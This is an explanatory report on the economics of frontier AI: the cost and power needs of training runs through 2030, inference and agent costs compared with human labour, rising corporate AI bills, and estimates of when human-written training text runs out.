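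Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of spending on research and training compute at OpenAI, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' output. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are left out of the final runs, so three companies are too few to settle the question. Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending because chips stand idle more often during experiments.

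The price of a final training run understates the cost of being first, because a frontier laboratory also pays for failed experiments. A follower that knows what worked can skip many of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a developer could reproduce a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for single-digit millions in 2026.

Users have since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and users. It reportedly spent $16 billion on compute that year, so about $8 billion went to research and training. It planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, and an even split would put research compute at about $25 billion, five times the 2024 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared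 with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Chips and power through 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined what could stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated how large a run each potential limit would allow and concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible.

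| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | nine-month run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the limit most likely to bind first, followed by chips. Data had the widest range.

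The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run that Epoch AI described for 2030 would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. The main obstacles to making that many were fast memory, which manufacturers had nearly sold out until 2026, and packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Production has since grown quickly, and the world's stock of H100-equivalents roughly tripled in 2025.

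To estimate the power, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100s, each drawing about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times more energy-efficient, that developers would switch to a less precise number format that halves the energy, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much as Llama 3.1, or about 6 GW.

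Epoch AI later repeated the forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US electricity industry's research organisation. They expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. In both forecasts, compute grows four- to fivefold a year or close to it, but in the joint one, runs lengthen by only 10–20% a year because developers want to use new methods soon after inventing them. A shorter run uses the same energy in less time, so it draws more power. The joint forecast didn't model whether utilities could supply that much power, and its upper end is especially uncertain.

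New power plants are usually quicker to build than the grid connections they need. In 2024, developers could build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but new transmission lines took about ten years and often met political opposition. In the US, new plants waited an average of five years for permission to connect, and buyers waited up to two years for large transformers. Using an existing plant can also cause disputes. Two utilities opposed Amazon's plan to take 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs.

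These delays have not stopped the largest projects. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, a single site would reach 4 GW about a year and a half later and 16 GW in a little over three years, which is early enough for the EPRI forecast. But these figures cover only projects that got power, so they don't show how many others the grid has delayed or prevented.

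A developer can also train a model across several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of text, and the sites exchange their results only when they adjust the parameters. Even on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, signal travel would add only about 0.11 seconds to each exchange. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way, though the distance between its data centres is not public.

China, by contrast, has abundant electricity but fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

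### The latency wall

Buying more equipment can overcome a shortage of chips or power, but not the latency wall. Pretraining processes text in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each one. Each batch uses the parameters from the previous adjustment, so the batches must run one after another. A run therefore lasts at least as long as the number of batches multiplied by the shortest possible time per batch.

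The shortest time per batch depends on how many layers the model has, because a transformer passes every token through its layers in order. Each layer takes four large matrix multiplications in succession to make predictions and four more, on a reverse pass, to work out the adjustments. Sharing a multiplication among more chips speeds up the arithmetic, but starting one still takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from eight neighbouring chips takes about 9.2. The eight multiplications therefore take at least about 110 microseconds per layer, however small each chip's share of the work.

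In its main example, Epoch AI rounded this up to 120 microseconds and assumed a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4 is rumoured to have used. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 700 trillion parameters needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, which leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch AI assumed, 700 trillion parameters is the most a developer could train in nine months. The run would take about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

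These assumptions also determine how quickly the minimum training time rises with compute. The number of batches grows in proportion to model size, the time per batch grows with the cube root of model size, and total compute grows with the square of model size. A run with ten times the compute therefore takes at least 4.6 times as long. Halving the delay per layer would allow a run with 2.8 times the compute in the same nine months.

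Actual clusters are slower than the example because very large models need more than eight chips per multiplication, and messages between servers take longer. With 2,000 chips sharing the work, each layer takes about 400 microseconds, and the largest possible run falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is still 35 times larger than the run Epoch AI expects in 2030. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a critical size the extra text barely improves each adjustment. Engineers could also raise the limit by connecting the chips more directly or designing models with fewer layers.

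### Whether the pace can last

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, again found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It expected the largest models of 2030 to take 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The clusters would cost about $200 billion to buy, though the amortised cost of each model would be billions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030, but notes that experts disagree on whether energy and data will force a change of approach.

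Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs, however. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found a similar doubling time for a different measure, the performance of leading individual clusters. Their number of chips and performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

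If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and chip capacity only 2.5-fold, the largest runs must take a growing share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* put that share at about 2.5% in 2025. If runs grow 1,000-fold in five years while installed capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, or 98-fold in total, the share reaches about 26%, assuming that runs last as long as before. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this was the largest share one run could plausibly take. If capacity grows only 2.3-fold a year, as *AI in 2030* projected, the share would be 39%. Without faster growth in chip production, the trend can therefore barely last until 2030.

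OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that if they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock of AI compute triples, they would use about 80% of that stock within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's spending on chips and data centres, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. Josh You expects a slowdown rather than a halt, since even constant spending would keep adding chips and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

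### A run ten times larger

The largest known run is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run ten times larger would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Denain and Wu give a formula for turning FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. With 30% utilisation and a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, Grok 4's run would take 468 million GPU-hours and cost about $0.94 billion. Over 100 days it would occupy about 195,000 H100s, close to the 200,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates xAI had at its Colossus 1 site in February 2025. At 1,700 watts per chip, these chips would draw 0.33 GW. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a site at about $30 billion per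 GW of total power, so a site for this run would cost about $10 billion.

A tenfold increase takes about a year and a half at the historical rate. Over that time, chips improving at recent rates would become 1.5 times more cost-effective, 1.7 times more energy-efficient and twice as fast. The last column of the table applies these gains and assumes the site becomes cheaper at the same rate as the rent.

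| | Grok 4's size | Ten times larger, same hardware | Ten times larger, with 18 months of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 100 days | 195,000 | 1.95 million | 0.96 million |
| Power | 0.33 GW | 3.3 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Rent for the run | $0.94 billion | $9.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Cost of building the site | $10 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |

Hardware gains cut the rent by a third, but the larger run still costs almost seven times as much as the smaller one. Its power demand would exceed the capacity of a single site like New Carlisle, so the developer would have to link two or more sites or train for longer. A 200-day run would need half the chips and half the power for the same rent.

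Utilisation affects the cost as much as the hardware does. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of the time writing out attempts. If utilisation fell to 10%, every figure in the table would triple. Switching to the 8-bit format would roughly halve the figures.

Experiments would add far more to the cost than the gains would save. If final runs stayed at 9.6% of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a $6.3 billion run would imply about $66 billion of research compute, which is more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its compute in 2026. To fund a run that size on a smaller budget, a developer would have to cut experiments or buy fewer chips to serve its users.

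## The cost of running a model

Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and the cost of serving them grows with every request. The price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year, but reasoning models and agents use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots did.

### How a request uses the chips

A model first reads the prompt and then writes the answer. The chips can process all the prompt's tokens together in one pass through the network, because every token is available from the start. Writing takes a separate pass for each token, because the 50th token can't be computed until the 49th is known. The chips store their intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass processes only the newest one. Passes still get slower as the text grows, because attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, must use stored results from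 more of them.

The processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory in every pass, and this can take much longer than the arithmetic. For example, a model with 35 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 70 billion bytes. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so fetching the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, about 70 billion operations, takes 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. With a single user, one H100 generates about 48 tokens a second and spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

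Providers reduce this waste by batching, which means adding a token to many users' answers in the same pass, so the chip fetches the parameters only once for the whole batch. With 100 users, the chip in the example writes up to 4,800 tokens a second, and at $2 an hour in rent the cost per million tokens falls from $11.60 to about $0.12. Real savings are smaller, because each user's stored results also take up memory and take time to read. A provider also needs enough simultaneous requests to fill its batches. It pays for idle chips too, so a chip that works only half the day costs twice as much per token as one that works all day.

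Running cost also depends on the model's design, because only active parameters, those used for a given token, add to the compute. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), this cuts the compute per token 18-fold without a proportionate loss of quality. Models of equal size can also run at different speeds. Bian, Yu and colleagues trained more than 200 models for *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) and found a 3-billion-parameter design that generated up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. They trained no larger models, so the gain might differ for frontier models.

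### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI measured how fast prices fall by taking scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and finding the cheapest later model that could match each one. GPT-4 cost about $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and answered 33% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, answered 53% correctly for $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4's score on this test fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, which end in March 2025, and Epoch AI wasn't sure they would last.

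Falling prices per token overstate the savings if newer models need more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the estimate was also about 5-fold, but with only 13 models the margin of error included no fall. Within GPQA, the cost of matching the highest group of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of matching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

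Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prices came from better methods. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the markup on these low. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they were left with a fall of about 3-fold a year. Prices for proprietary models fell faster partly because of thinner profit margins, which can't keep shrinking. Du dates the start of strong price competition to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek offered a model at $0.14.

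List prices have fallen more slowly. Du sorted models by price and found that prices fell about 1.9-fold a year among the cheapest models (halving every 1.1 years) and 1.6-fold a year in the middle group (halving every 1.55 years). Among models above $5 per million input tokens, an exponential trend explained only 3% of the variation in price. These figures are consistent with the faster ones because they compare models in the same price range whatever their performance, and each new model in a range tends to be better than the last.

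Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that costs fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, close to the rate given by Gundlach and colleagues. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about 3-fold over eight months, or 5-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would make the fall look faster than it is. It also played down its own earlier estimates, partly because they left out reasoning models.

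### Why each task takes more tokens

At the same time, the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model of the day on the same three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. They give an example of how both trends can hold. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times as much.

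Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, four times each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a programming question answered in one go. Most of the cost came from reading, because an agent works in steps and rereads its entire history at each one. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total reading grows with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes ten times as many steps reads about a hundred times as much.

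It's hard to predict what an agent will cost. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost twice as much as the cheapest on average, and could cost up to 30 times as much. Professional programmers' estimates of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. The models' own advance estimates of their token use were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

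Spending more on a problem didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files over and over. Token use also differed between models by much more than the difficulty of the problems could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved. Some of the growth in token use is therefore waste that better agents could avoid.

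### An agent's bill and a human wage

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to finish a programming task that takes a person an hour. In each step it rereads everything so far, reads 1,500 new tokens, such as the contents of a file, and writes 500. In total it writes 25,000 tokens, reads 75,000 new ones and rereads about 2.45 million. Assume that a provider charges $25 per million tokens written and $5 per million read. Providers typically charge about a tenth as much for rereading, because they can reuse stored results. The bill is then about $2.20, or $13 without the discount.

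A chat in which the same model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 600 costs about two cents. The agent uses 1,200 times as many tokens as the chat but costs only 100 times as much, because most of its tokens are text that it rereads cheaply.

A software engineer costs about $120 an hour, the figure used in Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), so the agent costs about 2% as much. The table extends the example to a task ten times longer, with ten times as many steps. Its last column divides every price by 5 to 10, the typical drop from a year of progress.

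| | One-hour task | Ten-hour task | Ten-hour task, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Tokens reread | 2.45 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| Agent's bill | $2.20 | $135 | $13–27 |
| Human cost | $120 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Agent's cost per human hour | $2.20 | $13.50 | $1.30–2.70 |

A ten-hour task costs about 60 times as much as a one-hour task, so the agent's cost per hour of human work rises 6-fold. A year of falling prices roughly cancels that rise. In practice, agents summarise old steps to shorten their history, which makes long tasks much cheaper. But a ten-hour task may need a newer, more expensive model.

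Failed attempts can add more to the cost of a task than tokens do. If an agent succeeds only half the time and an engineer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, each one-hour task completed successfully costs about $64, of which only $4.50 is for tokens.

### Training compute and inference compute

A developer can reach a given score by training a larger model or by letting a smaller one work longer, for example by writing more reasoning or trying a problem several times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that reaching the same score with a tenth of the training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. But performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher at any amount of inference compute. Larger models also gain more from each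 extra token on long, hard tasks, so smaller models have more trouble catching up on them.

The exchange also replaces a one-time cost with a recurring one. Suppose a training run costs $400 million, roughly the estimate for GPT-4.5, and the resulting model answers a hard question for one cent. Training with a tenth of the compute saves $360 million, but by MIRI's ratio the smaller model needs 25 cents of inference to answer equally well. The extra 24 cents per answer uses up the saving after 1.5 billion answers. A service that answers 100 million such questions a day would reach that point in 15 days, but a laboratory that wanted to solve a thousand research problems would never reach it.

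A developer that relies on inference needs less money before it releases a model, but its customers pay more for each hard task. It can also use inference compute during training, by having one model work through problems at length and training another on the results. Like pretraining, this is a one-off cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* treats the division of inference compute between training and deployment as more important than whether pretraining has stopped improving models.

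### Whether recent progress is affordable

Ord argues that some recent progress comes from rising spending on inference, and that this spending can't keep growing at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's summary, he holds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers must keep paying for more inference to get the benefit. He also compared two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

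Epoch AI considers the 10,000-fold figure weak because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the slopes are based on a handful of points. Efficiency also depends on the method. In one comparison, a reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning at first, since it was a small part of its training bill. Epoch AI does agree with Ord that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference is often the cheaper way to improve results.

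Ord's evidence on agents comes from the research group METR, which measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had published a chart showing how each model's time horizon grew with spending per task. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length in human hours to get an hourly rate. Each model's hourly rate had a lowest point, beyond which extra spending brought diminishing returns.

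At that point the rate ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Near the limit of what a model could do, the rate was far higher. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its gains began to level off permanently. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, and failed half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord concluded that METR's trend overstates what customers can afford, and that practical use of agents will fall further behind it over time.

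He called this moderate evidence and listed its weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models. The prices used for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated them from an older model. He didn't calculate the trend over time, which his argument depends on. That trend can't be calculated from the total cost of METR's tests, because METR often keeps spending long after a model has stopped improving.

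*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a rising cost per task doesn't show that progress is unaffordable. If an agent goes from doing one-hour tasks for $2 to doing ten-hour tasks for $20, its cost per task rises tenfold, but its cost per hour of human work stays the same. Only a rise in cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task reduces the room for further gains. Redwood suspects that most of the progress of 2025 came from models that could do longer tasks at the same share of human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The curves in the paper are invented to illustrate the argument, so they can't show which kind of progress took place.

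Data from Gundlach and colleagues can partly answer the question. A benchmark question takes a person as long to answer one year as the next, so any rise in a model's cost per question is a rise relative to human cost. They found that this cost rose for the best models on all three tests. When they held the cost of running the test fixed, improvement on GPQA slowed by about half, which supports Ord. It slowed by only 15% on the mathematics test and 19% on the programming test, which is closer to Redwood's view. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved models at mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference.

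The size of the cost matters as well as its growth. Among models with the best trade-off between price and score, the median cost of running all of GPQA Diamond, about 200 questions, was $0.08. That cost could rise a thousandfold and still be far below an expert's wage. On other tasks, developers have already spent more than a person would charge. OpenAI paid about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve in minutes.

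Epoch AI's other objection is that Ord examined only models that were among the best at release, so he couldn't see how quickly their abilities got cheaper. If an agent can first do a job at ten times the human cost, and prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, it will match the human cost in 12 to 17 months. The delay Ord describes between agents being able to do a job and being worth paying for would then be real but short. However, these price falls were measured mostly on short questions, and there is much less evidence for long agent tasks. Epoch AI itself expects that models below some size can't be good general-purpose agents, which would eventually slow the fall in prices.

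### Users' bills and the shortage of capacity

In 2026, many AI companies moved from fixed subscriptions to charging by the token, so businesses began paying for the rise in token use. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI agents by March, according to Hindustan Times' *Corporate America Is Starting to Ration AI as Cost Skyrockets*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley's Biggest Spenders* (2026) puts the date in April. A company's bill used to depend on how many employees had access, but it now depends on how much text their agents read and write, which finance departments find much harder to forecast.

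Some users' bills have approached the cost of employing someone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that an engineer's yearly token budget might come to half their base salary. In June, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the heaviest users among businesses were spending about $7,500 per employee a month, and that Uber had capped its employees at $1,500. At $120 an hour, $7,500 would pay for about 62 hours of an engineer's time and $1,500 for 12.5. One employee at another company ran up more than $150,000 in a month. The heaviest spenders are extreme cases and don't represent companies in general.

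Part of the increase came from companies encouraging employees to use AI. Amazon ranked its employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Both later dropped their leaderboards. *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that other companies are saving money by splitting work into small steps and giving each one to the cheapest model that can do it. A consultant quoted in the story said that a large model cost $15 per million tokens, while a small one could cost five cents. Capelouto (2026) reported in *AI costs are rising for organizations, reports warn* that by October two large consulting firms were asking whether companies could sustain their AI spending.

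Demand still kept growing. Google said in May 2026 that it processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's researchers roughly doubled their use of coding agents every month up to October, measured by what that use would cost outside customers.

The supply of chips limits how much of this demand providers can meet. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to November 2026 the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its total AI compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Google's sevenfold growth in tokens is faster than the growth in agent capacity, though its count includes much more than agents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

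Epoch AI's researchers therefore expected a compute shortage soon, which would be worst for agents that read long inputs. They thought the price of using the best models would rise and that users unwilling to pay it would move to smaller ones. Those users might not lose much if, as the researchers also expected, small models quickly matched the best models of mid-2026.

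## How much human-written text is left

Training sets for language models have more than doubled in size each year, but the amount of text on the web grows by only an estimated 0–10% a year. If both trends continue, a developer will eventually want more text than people have published. The standard estimate of when that will happen comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper mainly by researchers at Epoch AI, who revised it in 2024.

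### The stock of text

Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, though the number could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Multiplying these figures gives about 440 trillion tokens. When they let each figure vary within its margin of error, they got a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that developers use to build most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion.

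Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the size of the whole web from the number of people who write on it. From statistics that large platforms report, they calculated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They added up such contributions over the years and got 3,100 trillion tokens, including material that search engines can't reach. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, but the researchers doubt that developers will train on much of this. Doing so would violate users' privacy, the posts are probably lower in quality than ordinary web pages, and rival companies control the platforms. Even if one developer got all of it, the extra text would last only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year.

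Much of the indexed web is also poor training material. Models trained on RefinedWeb, an open set of carefully filtered web pages, can outperform models trained on collections of books and articles. Another team got its best results from only about a tenth of the Common Crawl text it started with. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, though a model learns less from each pass. Experiments suggested that repetition could be worth up to 15 times as much text, but Villalobos and colleagues assumed no more than five times, because the passes needed for a 15-fold gain would waste compute.

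After these adjustments, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version. Images and video could add to it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images and video amount to about 1,650 trillion tokens, but Epoch AI later estimated about 400 trillion. It is also unclear how much training on images improves a model's language ability.

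### How much text a training run needs

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the amount of text needed to use a given amount of compute. A run with N parameters and D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOP. Under the rule, N = D/20, so C = 0.3D² and D = √(C/0.3). The table applies this formula to Grok 4's run, larger runs, and the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The last column shows the tokens needed if developers train on 100 tokens per parameter.

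| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Share of the effective stock | Tokens at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 14% | 91 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 43% | 289 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 136% | 913 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 272% | 1,830 trillion |

The best tenth of the indexed web contains more text than a training run of Grok 4's size needs, but the 2030 run would need more than the entire indexed web, including its low-quality text.

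Demand for training text grows with the square root of compute, so the tenfold uncertainty about the stock becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about the largest training run it can supply, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, runs reach the low end in late 2026 and the high end in mid-2029. With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, they reach the limit around the start of 2028.

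Developers don't always follow the rule, partly because training on more tokens per parameter makes a model cheaper to run. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, not far above the 11.5 trillion that the rule gives for its compute. But it trained Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version on about ten times the rule's number of tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion version on nearly a hundred times that number. This overtraining uses up text faster. With the same compute, training on five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text.

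Reinforcement learning reduces the demand for human-written text, because the model writes most of the text it trains on. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which it generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. If a developer spent half of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP budget on reinforcement learning, pretraining would need 29 trillion tokens rather than 41 trillion. The rule may also fit poorly for models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token, since Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from models that use all of them. A developer short of text can also train a larger model on fewer tokens than the rule recommends.

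### The exhaustion dates

Villalobos and colleagues combined two forecasts of demand. One started from the largest training sets of 2024, roughly 10 trillion tokens, and extended the historical growth of about 2.4-fold a year. The other applied the formula above to a forecast of compute. Their median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole effective stock in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers overtrain fivefold, the date moves to 2027 and the run takes about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With hundredfold overtraining, the date would have been 2025.

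The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that a good training set was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The finding that filtered web text works at least as well as curated text raised the estimate about fivefold, and the finding that models can learn from repeated text raised it another two- to fivefold. The four-year delay in the forecast came from researchers learning to use text they had discounted, rather than from any sudden growth in the amount of writing. Better methods could move the date again, but a second tenfold gain would be harder to find on the indexed web because the estimate already counts up to 40% of it.

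Later evidence has not narrowed the range much. *AI in 2030* found that training sets for language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, slightly faster than the earlier estimate. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would grow to about 300 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI concluded that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data in general would not.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 2026–2032 range for when models might run out of data, and adds that leading researchers say the pool of high-quality text is already exhausted. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their training sets. The report also cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has generated more than half of newly published online articles since January 2025. Villalobos and colleagues counted only human writing,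 so many new web pages probably add nothing to the stock they estimated, and developers have to work harder to tell which pages people wrote.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The file can't force them to comply, but two 2025 studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obey it.

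The best-known study of these requests, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), examined 14,000 web domains behind three open training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these sets came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service also restricted 45% of C4, but most crawlers ignore such terms.

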